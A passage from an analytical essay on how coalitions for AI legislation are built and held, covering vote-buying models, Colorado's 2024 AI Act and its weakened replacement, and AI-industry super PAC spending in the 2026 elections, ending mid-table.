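| Parties include their neighbours on a policy scale | Such coalitions exist, but apparently not for the reason Axelrod gave |

The pair's own explanation did best, which is a reason to want further tests. The second explanation had done better in an earlier study by its author. In *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, Crombez (1994) found support for it in eleven democracies. In his theory, a large, central party can govern alone even without a majority, while a small party far from the centre ends up in a surplus coalition.

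Evidence from Brazil fits the insurance explanation less well. If leaders added parties because they feared defections, they should have done so more when party discipline was weak. But *Oversized Government Coalitions in Latin America* found that supermajority rules and two-chamber politics predicted surplus coalitions in Brazil between 1989 and 2010, while measures of party discipline did not. Some of the "surplus" may therefore have been votes the president needed at a stage with a higher threshold, as happened with frontier AI bills.

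Tuttnauer points out in *Supersize me* that oversized cabinets are the norm in Finland, Switzerland and Israel. Because the pattern persists in the same few countries, their institutions and habits may explain it as much as any leader's fear of defection does.

These findings apply only partly to single bills. A cabinet must hold together for years, but a bill needs its votes on only a few days. Cabinet parties usually vote as blocs and divide ministries among themselves, while an American legislator can back one bill and owe its sponsor nothing afterwards. The cabinet studies also count the parties that joined a government, not the pledges its leaders thought they had, so they can't show how many extra votes a campaign should secure for one roll call. The studies are more useful after a bill becomes law, because its supporters must then stay together for years, as a cabinet does.

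### Keeping a law after it passes

Most laws remain in force until the legislature replaces them. Baron and Bowen (2013), in *Dynamic Coalitions*, adapted Baron and Ferejohn's bargaining game to reflect this. In every period, the members bargain again over how to divide a dollar, and the existing division continues if a new proposal fails.

With three members, for example, two may agree to take half each. If they abandon that agreement, a new pair forms at random, and each of the three gets a third on average. Both partners therefore prefer to defend the existing division, provided they care enough about later periods. The third member gets nothing from it and would prefer that a new pair form.

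Coalitions in Baron and Bowen's model can include surplus members. People who receive something from the existing policy may also want to replace it, because they expect to do better in a new negotiation. Likewise, a legislator may vote for a law but be unwilling to defend it later. Some coalitions in the model tolerate small changes in who gets what but break up after large ones. They suggest this may explain why some governments survive minor shocks and fall in crises.

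### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

An AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 lost some of its most important backers within weeks. The law addressed *algorithmic discrimination* rather than frontier AI, and it had no provisions on catastrophic risk. Algorithmic discrimination means unlawful discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from 1 February 2026 developers of high-risk systems and the organisations that used them, known as deployers, would have to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Deployers would also have to assess their systems' effects and let people appeal against adverse decisions.

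Colorado, like California, requires a majority of all members to pass a bill, which means 33 of 65 votes in the House and 18 of 35 in the Senate. The act passed the House 41–22, with eight votes to spare, and the Senate approved the final text 28–7, with ten to spare. Abstention had no visible effect in the House. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) lists only two absent members, one from each party, and shows that 39 of the 41 yes votes came from Democrats.

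Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed the act in May 2024 but expressed reservations. In June, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, promised in a joint letter to revise it. They were also willing to delay enforcement, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

This resembles a leader turning against a bill, except that the bill was already law. Polis could veto any replacement he disliked, Weiser would have to enforce the act, and Rodriguez led the Senate's majority party. Other Democrats had strong reasons to follow them, and a margin of eight House votes was little protection against their defection.

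"Defection" may be too harsh a word for what the three did. Rodriguez continued to defend the act's aims, and an official who finds that a law won't work has good reason to amend it. The letter nevertheless showed opponents that the act was open to renegotiation almost two years before it was due to apply.

### The failed deal and the delay

An attempt to revise the act failed in the 2025 regular session. Polis then called a special session in August, mainly to deal with a budget shortfall, and asked legislators to consider the act again. TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* describes how a compromise collapsed within days. A late amendment would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a person harmed by a decision could recover the full damages from either. Business and technology groups opposed the amendment,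 and Rodriguez no longer saw a way to pass the bill in the Senate.

He complained that the technology industry had turned against the compromise "overnight", the Kiowa County Press reported. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, replied that the deal had fallen short and that Colorado could now write clearer rules. These groups had no votes, but their opposition turned enough senators against the bill at once to sink it, much like the loss of a caucus in the earlier example.

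The legislature instead postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026. The House approved the delay 48–14, and The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that all but two of the members voting no were Democrats. One of them, Brianna Titone, had sponsored the 2024 act and the failed compromise. She removed her name from the bill once it merely delayed the act. (Reports of the Senate vote vary between 32–2 and 29–3, probably because the Senate voted twice, as the timeline in Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) shows.)

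The act would have taken effect in February unless the legislature passed a new law. Most legislators preferred a delay to letting it begin, so the industry could reject the compromise without much fear of getting the original law. The act's defenders therefore gained little from their critics' need to pass a new law.

### The replacement

Polis then formed a working group of technology, business, labour and legal leaders, whose framework became Senate Bill 189. While the group was working, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a federal judge temporarily barred Weiser from beginning enforcement, according to PPC Land (2026).

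The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the bill passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1 in May. Polis signed it two days after it reached him. The larger majority came with a much weaker law. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that the legislature removed the duty of care against discrimination, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. People must still be told when such software influences an important decision about them. After an adverse decision, they can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider.

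The legislature also settled the liability dispute on terms closer to the industry's. Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that developers and deployers who break the state's existing anti-discrimination law are responsible in proportion to their fault. Until 2030, companies also get 60 days to correct a violation, though the attorney general may deny this right to those who break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

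Some of these changes may have improved the law. The original act required developers to make detailed disclosures to the attorney general, while the replacement requires them to explain their systems to the deployers who must use them correctly. School organisations had said they couldn't afford to comply with the original by February 2026. Supporters of the new bill ranged from the state's American Civil Liberties Union to its Chamber of Commerce, according to TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. But Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, told legislators that the bill "may be the best we can do right now" and did not properly protect workers.

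The 91 yes votes in the two chambers are also a poor measure of how many legislators will defend the new law. Representative Javier Mabrey, whose vote was not needed for passage, voted yes because he thought some regulation was better than none, and he promised to seek stronger protections the following year.

Weiser's department must write rules to carry out the law, and outside groups soon began using that process to press for changes. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules in the same proceeding.

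The 2024 act never took effect. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) gave 1 January 2027 as the replacement's starting date in *A view from DC*, and the draft rules keep that date. Weiser's department has said it will focus on egregious and intentional violations while companies adjust. The April court order may further delay the replacement, because it covers laws that amend the 2024 act and it is unclear whether a law that replaces the act counts.

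Frontier AI laws may be in less danger than Colorado's experience suggests. Colorado's act would have covered employers, lenders, landlords and schools, so many organisations had reason to seek changes. New York's and California's frontier laws apply to a small number of developers. These developers are far richer but have fewer natural allies among local businesses and public bodies.

The long wait before the act applied also helped its opponents. They had more than 20 months to change it before it cost them anything or anyone could point to a person it had helped. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, while the RAISE Act's wait is just over a year. An earlier start would give opponents less time to reopen a law, but also give developers less time to prepare, and a deadline they can't meet would give them a good argument for delay.

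## Why a larger majority can be cheaper to hold against a rival lobby

A coalition can lose legislators by chance or because their leader changed course, but it can also lose them to a rival lobby, which will start with the supporters who are easiest to win over. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, modelled this contest and found that the side that wants a bill can often spend less by winning more votes than it needs.

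The model has two "vote buyers", who offer legislators something in return for their votes. For an AI bill, "payment" has to mean a lawful inducement, such as an amendment, spending in a legislator's district, campaign help, or political cover (a reason the legislator can give voters for an awkward vote). The arithmetic is easiest to follow with money, but some of it fails when the inducement is a change to the bill.

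### Eighty legislators and one rival

The first buyer wants the bill to pass and makes each legislator an offer for a yes vote. The rival sees these offers, then makes its own. Each legislator takes the better offer, after allowing for how much he or she likes the bill. A buyer pays only those who vote its way. The rival will spend up to *W*, the value it places on defeating the bill, which may be far less than it could afford. If breaking the majority would cost at least *W*, the rival gives up and spends nothing.

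Suppose 80 legislators are indifferent to the bill and 41 votes pass it. If the first buyer wins exactly 41, the rival needs to win back only one of them and can offer that person all of *W*. The rival could pick any of the 41, so the first buyer must pay each of them *W*, for a total of 41*W*. If the first buyer adds a 42nd member, the rival has to win back two people and can offer them only *W*/2 each. The first buyer can then pay each member *W*/2, and the total drops to 21*W*.

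If the coalition has *k* spare votes, the rival must flip *k* + 1 members. Each of the 41 + *k* members must therefore get *W*/(*k* + 1), and the total is *W*(41 + *k*)/(*k* + 1).

| Coalition | Spare votes | Members the rival must flip | Payment to each member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 | 1 | *W* | 41*W* |
| 42 | 1 | 2 | *W*/2 | 21*W* |
| 50 | 9 | 10 | *W*/10 | 5*W* |
| 60 | 19 | 20 | *W*/20 | 3*W* |
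| 80 | 39 | 40 | *W*/40 | 2*W* |

The first buyer makes equal payments to leave no "soft spots", as Fehrler and Schneider (2019) put it in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*. If some members were cheaper to win back than others, the rival would target only those. The first buyer could then move money from the expensive members to the cheap ones and be safer without spending more.

Even the cheapest coalition here costs 2*W*, twice what the rival is willing to spend, so a first buyer that values the bill at less than that shouldn't bid. The rival has this advantage because it moves last and can concentrate its money where the first buyer's offers are weakest.

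### When the extra members dislike the bill

Now suppose the first 41 members are still indifferent, but every other member dislikes the bill and wants an extra *W*/10 to support it. The total becomes *W*(41 + *k*)/(*k* + 1) + *kW*/10.

| Coalition | Protection against the rival | Extra for members who dislike the bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 41*W* | 0 | 41*W* |
| 50 | 5*W* | 0.9*W* | 5.9*W* |
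| 60 | 3*W* | 1.9*W* | 4.9*W* |
| 70 | 2.3*W* | 2.9*W* | 5.2*W* |
| 80 | 2*W* | 3.9*W* | 5.9*W* |

The cheapest coalition now has 60 members instead of 80. Each new member lets the first buyer pay the others a little less, but this saving shrinks as the coalition grows, while the extra *W*/10 for each new member stays the same. Adding the 60th member saves about 0.155*W* on the other 59 and costs 0.15*W*. Adding the 61st would save only about 0.143*W* and cost about 0.148*W*.

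If the reluctant members disliked the bill four times as much, the cheapest coalition would have 50 members. If their dislike stayed the same but the rival became willing to spend four times as much, the cheapest coalition would include all 80. A campaign that expects heavy opposition spending therefore has a reason to pursue more of the reluctant legislators.

### Votes the rival cannot buy

Groseclose and Snyder concluded that minimal winning coalitions should be rare. In this example, the first buyer would stop at 41 members only if the 42nd disliked the bill by more than 20*W*, twenty times what the rival would spend on the whole legislature.

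Firm supporters can remove the savings from a larger majority. Suppose 40 members like the bill so much that *W* would not move any of them, and the campaign needs one more vote. Protecting that vote costs *W*. If the campaign recruits two indifferent members instead of one, each needs *W*/2, and if it recruits ten, each needs *W*/10, so the total is still *W*. If the additional recruits dislike the bill even slightly, a bare majority is cheapest.

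With 30 firm supporters, surplus votes still save money. Eleven recruits would cost 11*W*, while twenty would cost only 2*W*. Surplus votes lower the cost of protecting members whom the rival could win over, so they save less when the coalition has fewer such members.

A coalition is *flooded* if the buyer pays every member, as in the example with 80 indifferent legislators, and *non-flooded* if some members support the bill unpaid. This distinction mattered when Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found a mistake in the original paper. Groseclose and Snyder had said that a certain condition must hold whenever a bare majority is cheapest. Banks gave a counterexample and worked out the correct conditions, both for bare majorities and for coalitions of all legislators.

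In their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the correction and showed that their condition holds if the winning coalition is non-flooded. They added that another of Banks's results supports their broader claim that minimal coalitions should be rare. The mistake was about exactly when the exceptions occur and doesn't affect the arithmetic above.

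### Two chambers and a governor

*Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) studies the ratio by which the first buyer of votes must outspend the rival under different voting rules. When legislators have no preferences of their own, this ratio is called the *hurdle factor*. It is 2 when 41 of 80 votes are needed. It is almost 3 when 54 are needed, as for a veto override in California's Assembly, because the rival then has to win back only 27 of the 80 members.

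A rival can defeat a bill by stopping it at any one stage, so if the legislature cannot override a veto, the first buyer must make each of California's three main stages cost the rival at least *W*. This takes 5*W* in all, with 2*W* going to the Assembly (*W*/40 per member), 2*W* to the Senate (*W*/20 per senator) and *W* to the governor.

Surplus votes lower the price of protecting a legislator, but nobody can recruit a spare governor, as SB 1047's supporters found.

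Le Breton and colleagues also found that the prices in this game have little to do with the Shapley–Shubik index, which does not include the preferences that these buyers know and take into account.

### An experiment with simulated legislators

Fehrler and Schneider tested the theory on students in Zurich, who played the two lobbies in a contest over seven simulated legislators. Passing the bill was worth 300 points to the first lobby. The experimenters varied how much the bill's defeat was worth to the rival lobby and how much the legislators disliked the bill.

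| Value of defeat to the rival | Each legislator's dislike of the bill | Predicted coalition | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 | 25 |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 | 128 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 | 109 |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6 | 238 |
| 180 | 19.5 | No offers | 0 |

In four of these five cases, the most common number of legislators who received offers matched the prediction, although the average differed from it in all five. Students made fewer offers when legislators disliked the bill more, as predicted.

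The fourth case was the exception. The rival is willing to spend more there than in the second case, so the theory predicts a larger coalition, but the average number of offers fell because about a third of the first lobbies made none. Those lobbies could have won the bill for 238 points and kept 62, but they may have thought protecting six reluctant legislators was too expensive.

The results suggest that people can work out the value of surplus votes for themselves when the stakes are clear. They don't show how real legislators respond to lobbying, because the experimenters programmed the legislators in the experiment to take the best offer.

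Another part of the experiment dealt with an old objection from the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, who saw no reason why one lobby should have to move first when its rival can approach legislators at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder defended the assumption by arguing that a new bill must beat the existing law, so its supporters have to build a majority first, and defenders of the existing law can then attack that majority. The same order applies if a coalition has to survive several sessions.

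That defence works well for AI bills, whose opponents can keep lobbying until the governor signs. The roles were reversed in the fight over the 2025 moratorium, whose supporters wanted to change the law and so had to build the majority. Ted Cruz's deal with Marsha Blackburn would have left them with exactly the 50 votes they needed to keep the provision. In this model, a majority with no spare votes is the most expensive kind to protect.

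When both lobbies move at once, surplus coalitions become less common but don't disappear. Fehrler and Schneider give an example with three legislators who slightly dislike the bill and a rival lobby that values the bill's defeat at 2. If the bill's supporters moved first, they would make offers to all three legislators at a total cost of 5. If both sides move together, the supporters make offers to all three only a quarter of the time and to two otherwise, spending 2.25 on average and winning at least 96 per cent of the time. They can accept a small risk of losing because the rival no longer sees their offers before choosing which legislators to target. In the laboratory, most of the predicted patterns still appeared when both sides moved at once, though the theory predicted behaviour less accurately.

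### Counter-offers and promises that depend on winning

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, the first buyer cannot respond to the rival's offers. In Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky's *Vote Buying* (2004), the two sides instead keep raising their offers until neither wants to continue. In one version, the offers are promises that a side keeps only if it wins, and the case for buying surplus votes disappears. Each side in turn assembles the cheapest majority it can, so the promises go to members near the middle.

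Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev prefer the bill to no bill by 5, 4, 3 and 2, and Ellen opposes it. The opponents have one vote and need three, so even if the campaign promises nothing, they must promise Carla more than 3 and Dev more than 2. Ignoring rounding, they win only if their budget exceeds the campaign's by at least 5. If Dev had also opposed the bill, an advantage of 3 would have been enough.

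Dev is a surplus supporter who still makes the bill harder to defeat, but the campaign has no reason to buy a supporter like him in advance, because it can wait for the attack and then respond. How much a campaign should spend on spare votes depends partly on whether it will have time to respond. A late-night amendment or a lobbying push just before the final vote is closer to Groseclose and Snyder's model, while months of open negotiation are closer to Dekel and colleagues'.

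Sometimes a lobby has no rival. Chen and Zápal (2021), in *Sequential Vote Buying*, cite a finding that lobbying is one-sided on about a fifth of issues. A single buyer may still want more votes than it needs. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, explain why with the example of a three-member committee that needs two votes to pass a proposal. All three members want it to fail. Each would lose some amount between 0 and 1 if it passed. Every amount is equally likely, and only the member knows his own.

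If the buyer makes offers to two members, each knows the proposal passes only with his vote. To be certain of both, the buyer must offer each 1, the most a member could lose, so the total is 2.

If the buyer makes the same offer to all three members, a member's vote matters only when exactly one of the other two votes yes. Suppose each member votes yes if his loss would be below some cutoff *v*. The chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes is then 2*v*(1 − *v*), and a member whose loss is exactly *v* expects to lose 2*v*²(1 − *v*) by voting yes. This expected loss is highest when *v* is 2/3, at 8/27. If the buyer offers slightly more than 8/27, a member at any cutoff would gain by voting yes, so all three do. She pays about 8/9 in total, less than half of what two votes would have cost.

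The proposal passes even though Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume that members settle on the pattern of voting that gives it the smallest chance of passing, so poor coordination among members doesn't explain the result. When members vote simultaneously and receive equal offers, the buyer's cheapest plan is to make offers to at least one and a half times the winning threshold, minus one, or to every member if the committee is smaller than that. With 80 members and a threshold of 41, the buyer would make offers to at least 61.

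*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), an earlier version of the work, showed that the plan fails if offers are secret. Members who see only their own offers will suspect that the buyer has approached just enough people to win, so each holds out for the full 1. A campaign whose supporters dread casting the deciding vote therefore has a reason to publicise how many others have signed up. The 2019 paper applies the same logic to party whips, who can enforce discipline more easily when members expect a large margin.

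Chen and Zápal's buyer also has no rival, but she approaches members one at a time and promises to pay only if the policy passes. She buys exactly as many votes as she needs, and she pays almost nothing for them because each member she approaches knows she could replace him and still win. The possible replacements weaken his position even though they never receive an offer, just as Dev weakened Carla's position when she was a holdout. A campaign may therefore get much of the benefit of extra votes merely by showing that it could find them.

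### One text for everyone

President Lyndon Johnson won the support of Charles Halleck, a Republican congressman from Indiana, for the Civil Rights Act by offering him a NASA research facility at Purdue University. Chen and Zápal's examples of side payments include this deal, help on other bills, good committee seats and campaign funds. Campaign support is lawful, but explicitly exchanging it for a vote is not. Such benefits are *divisible*, meaning a leader can give more to one member and less to another. Halleck's facility did not change the Act, so supporters who cared only about civil rights had no reason to object.

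A frontier AI bill offers few such benefits. It might place a public computing centre in a particular district or reserve seats on an advisory body, as SB 53 did for labour organisations. But legislators and companies mostly ask for changes to the bill's wording, which is the same for every member.

Even spending is hard to divide precisely among legislators. The political scientist Gregory Martin examined 31 US federal spending bills and found that most of the formulas for distributing money used five or fewer factors, which removed more than 90 per cent of a proposer's freedom to target particular members. A formula that helps one hesitant member also helps others in similar districts, including some who vote no. For this reason, Martin's model predicts oversized coalitions even without a rival lobby.

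When a campaign wins support by changing the text of its bill, it cannot choose the size of its coalition separately from the bill's content. A concession that adds members can make existing ones easier for the rival lobby to win over.

Suppose 50 members support a bill that needs 41 votes, and the rival would have to offer each of them 4 to change sides. To defeat the bill, the rival must flip ten members, at a total cost of 40. The campaign then softens the audit clause to win five more votes. Half of the original supporters wanted strict audits, and the rival can now flip each of them for 1. The other half prefer the new text, so flipping each of them takes 5. The five new supporters are lukewarm and would also change sides for 1.

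The bill has gained five votes and now has 55, so the rival must flip 15 members instead of 10. But 30 members can be flipped for 1 each, so the attack costs only 15, less than half of what it cost before. If the campaign had instead won the new supporters with separate benefits that made them as firm as the others, the attack would have cost 60.

A shared text can also help the campaign. Suppose the original bill defined a reportable incident so vaguely that all 50 supporters had doubts about it, and a clearer definition raises the price of turning each of them from 4 to 5. The rival, which needs to turn 10 of them, must now spend 50 instead of 40 to defeat the bill. The campaign would have had to pay all 50 supporters to get the same result with money, but it has to write the better definition only once.

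The single-buyer result of Louis-Sidois and Musolff doesn't carry over to amendments. In their model, members accept small offers because they are paid only if they vote yes. A legislator who wants an amendment gets it whenever the bill passes, however he votes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff note in their 2019 paper that when payments depend only on the outcome, the buyer can no longer exploit members' belief that their votes won't matter. If a legislator expects the bill to pass comfortably, he can vote no to please its opponents and still get the amendment.

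Amendments have one advantage over private favours, which Chen and Zápal call "explainability". A legislator who votes against her district's usual preferences can show voters a provision in the bill that she obtained for them, whereas help with an unrelated bill is harder to defend in public. Some members may therefore support a frontier AI bill only if its text changes, whatever else the campaign offers.

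Opponents can also use the bill's text to win votes. The rival in Groseclose and Snyder's model wants to preserve the existing law, but a developer that dislikes a strict bill may prefer a mild one to none. It can draft a weaker version and offer it to the moderate members, so that they have something to support if they leave the original coalition. One such draft might attract all of them at once, and the campaign could lose ten or fifteen votes without the developer having to win over each member separately.

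## Whether wide margins protect lawmakers from AI industry spending

A lobby that loses a vote can still spend money against the winning lawmakers at their next election. A wide margin arguably protects them, because an opponent must frighten more legislators to stop a bill that has votes to spare, just as a rival vote buyer must win more of them back. And once the bill is law, unseating one of its supporters does not repeal it.

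A wide margin makes the deciding votes on a pending bill harder to shift, but it does much less to protect current and potential sponsors. An opponent may want to punish the bill's sponsor or discourage legislators elsewhere from writing similar bills, rather than change the result on that bill.

### One sponsor among sixty supporters

Suppose 60 members of an 80-seat chamber support a bill that needs 41 votes, and an industry group can afford to attack one of them at the next election. An attack would lower that member's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points, and each member values the seat at 100 units, so the target's expected loss is 20 units. If the group chose its target at random, each supporter would have a 1 in 60 chance of being attacked, for an expected loss of about 0.3 units. With only 41 supporters, the expected loss would be about 0.5 units. Hardly anyone who wanted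 the bill would vote against it to avoid either loss.

But the group will not choose its target at random. Ana wrote the bill and everyone knows it, so suppose she has a 90% chance of being the target. Her expected loss is then 18, whether the bill passes with 41 votes or all 80.

Ben is thinking of sponsoring a similar bill in another state, which would be worth 10 to him. He will go ahead only if he thinks the chance of an attack is below one half. He will judge that chance by what happened to Ana, and the number of people who voted with her will hardly matter. Threats also cost the group little, because it pays for an attack only if it carries one out. A single well-publicised defeat may discourage dozens of people in Ben's position.

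Shared authorship would protect Ana better than extra votes would. If she and five colleagues led the bill equally, and the group could still afford only one attack and picked its target at random, each would have an expected loss of about 3.3. But she would have to share the credit, and the group could instead target whichever of the six held the weakest seat.

### The groups and their money

Most of the election money comes through *super PACs*, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising for or against candidates, provided they don't coordinate with the candidates. The AI groups follow the example of Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as collecting a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and supporting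 allies in both parties. After the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake publicly took credit.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, is the AI industry's largest political spending network. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. It spends on Democrats through one super PAC, Think Big, and on Republicans through another, American Mission.

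The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Its co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios that it would keep backing candidates who favour a national framework with strong guardrails (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a tracker of technology money in politics, describes the aim more critically, as heading off stricter regulation by overriding state laws. Both descriptions involve a single national rule and differ mainly on how strict it would be.

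Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads the Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

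Anthropic's own contribution is harder to trace. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PACs, on condition that the money not go to elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists another $30 million that the nonprofit received from undisclosed sources. Election filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) show that Public First Action and Public First supplied about $19.5 million of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by the end of September. The nonprofit could have paid for all its election work without using Anthropic's gift. But a gift that covers public education frees other donors' money for advertising, so Anthropic's contribution can still affect the result.

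Critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its own business. One could suspect the same of the investors behind Leading the Future, who would gain from lighter rules. Neither suspicion shows whether the rules are good.

Several smaller groups joined in. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, funds You Can Push Back, which mainly supports AI regulation. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules, and the Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Meta has its own committees for state elections. By June 2026 they had spent about $1.9 million, and two other committees held $45 million and $20 million that they had not spent, with the $20 million meant for California. Those sums matter to the people who write state AI bills because a state legislative race usually costs far less than a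 race for Congress.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, ran in 2026 for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving. The Democratic primary on 23 June had eight candidates. Think Big spent more than $8 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm spent about $15 million supporting him. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* cites a ranking by AdImpact, an advertising database, that puts the race as the second most expensive House primary on record.

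Think Big also attacked Bores on subjects other than AI. One advertisement linked him to work that his former employer, the data company Palantir, did for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. His lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter that called the claim false. City & State (2026) reported in January that Bores said that he never worked on that contract and that he left Palantir because of it, although the controversy had begun well before he left. Groups on both sides of the AI dispute have mostly advertised on other subjects, such as healthcare, the cost of living and corruption, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*.

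This limits how much a wide margin can protect a sponsor. A legislator might answer an attack on the RAISE Act by pointing out that large majorities in both houses voted for it, but that would not answer an advertisement about immigration.

Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won with 39 per cent of the vote, about four percentage points ahead of Bores. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Lasher told the two big AI companies in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of them, and then pledged to pursue much the same regulation as Bores.

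If Leading the Future wanted to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of that seat, it failed. But regardless of who won, it showed that leading such a bill invites an expensive attack. Bores believed this was its aim, saying in a statement published by WYSU (2026), "They set out to make people afraid to stand up to them."

Think Big's other spending fits his view. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which collects filings up to 1 December, lists spending on 17 candidates for Congress. The group supported 16 of them and opposed only Bores. It spent $8.16 million against him, 43 per cent of its total. The same money divided among the roughly 180 New York legislators who voted for the RAISE Act would have come to about $45,000 each. Attacking everyone who voted for a bill is impractical when the majority is large, but Think Big could easily afford to attack Bores, the sponsor.

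Lasher's treatment suggests that ordinary co-sponsors may be safer, but the evidence is weak because attacking him would have helped Bores, his closest rival.

Bores's defeat also did not change the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had signed six months earlier, so the claim about wide margins holds to that extent.

### What decided the primary

Think Big may not have decided the race, although NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Lasher was also Nadler's chosen successor, had worked for both Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and had the support of most of the Democratic establishment. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million to support Lasher. Bores had strong union support, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our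 Time”* (2026).

AI groups that wanted stricter rules spent about $19 million for Bores, more than twice what Think Big spent against him. But Think Big and the Bloomberg group together spent about $18 million, so outside spending was nearly equal on the two sides.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode AI, thinks the attack backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of the seat. Calvin's group campaigns for AI safety laws, so he has a reason to prefer this explanation. The attack did make Bores better known and brought him well-funded allies. But a candidate who starts a long campaign in single digits may also rise because voters learn who is running.

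### Why the spending totals differ

Reports of the money in the Bores race range from about $20 million to $27 million. They mostly cover different groups and dates.

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings of 10 June | $6.47 million | $3.90 million | Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Rogelberg, June | $8 million | $19 million | Think Big and all pro-safety groups |
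| Sledge, October | $21.3 million for both sides together | | The two main networks |
| Stan, November | Over $8.1 million | About $15 million | The two main networks |
| Transformer, filings to 1 December | $8.16 million | $15.03 million | Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC |

The December figures are the best guide to the two networks, and add up to $23.19 million. Rogelberg's larger total includes groups outside Public First. According to an earlier version of Transformer's tracker, two of them, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, had spent about $2.5 million for Bores by early June. Larsen had pledged $3.5 million. If You Can Push Back eventually spent all of that, its spending plus Dream NYC's $0.6 million and Jobs and Democracy's $15 million would come to almost exactly Rogelberg's $19 million.

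Sledge's total is about $1.9 million below the December filings, though it covers the same two networks. Super PACs report large purchases within a day or two and later file periodic reports, which can disagree with the first reports. In its *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), Jobs and Democracy PAC told the Federal Election Commission that the filing software had left a refunded advertising purchase in its periodic report. It also said that donated production work for another candidate appeared in a quick report but not in the later list of election spending. Such differences could explain the gap, as could the date Sledge collected the records.

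By 10 June, Think Big had spent nearly 80 per cent of its eventual total on the race, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC's report from the same day showed only about a quarter of its final amount. So most of the help for Bores arrived in the last two weeks, after voters had been seeing the attacks for months. A future sponsor who counts on allies to match an industry group's spending may have to wait a long time for them.

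### The general election

Some accounts of the November results combine AI and cryptocurrency money, which together came to about $250 million. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million, and AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Combining cryptocurrency and AI spending gives a misleading picture of the AI groups. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries had put $74.7 million behind the losing side in the first twelve competitive races to finish. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million of that on the Ohio Senate election, which Sherrod Brown won. AI groups risked far less in November. Their two main networks had already spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Sledge counted only 5 per cent of their direct spending as going to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future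 spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

White's list of competitive races includes nine in which AI groups had spent money, some of it during the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
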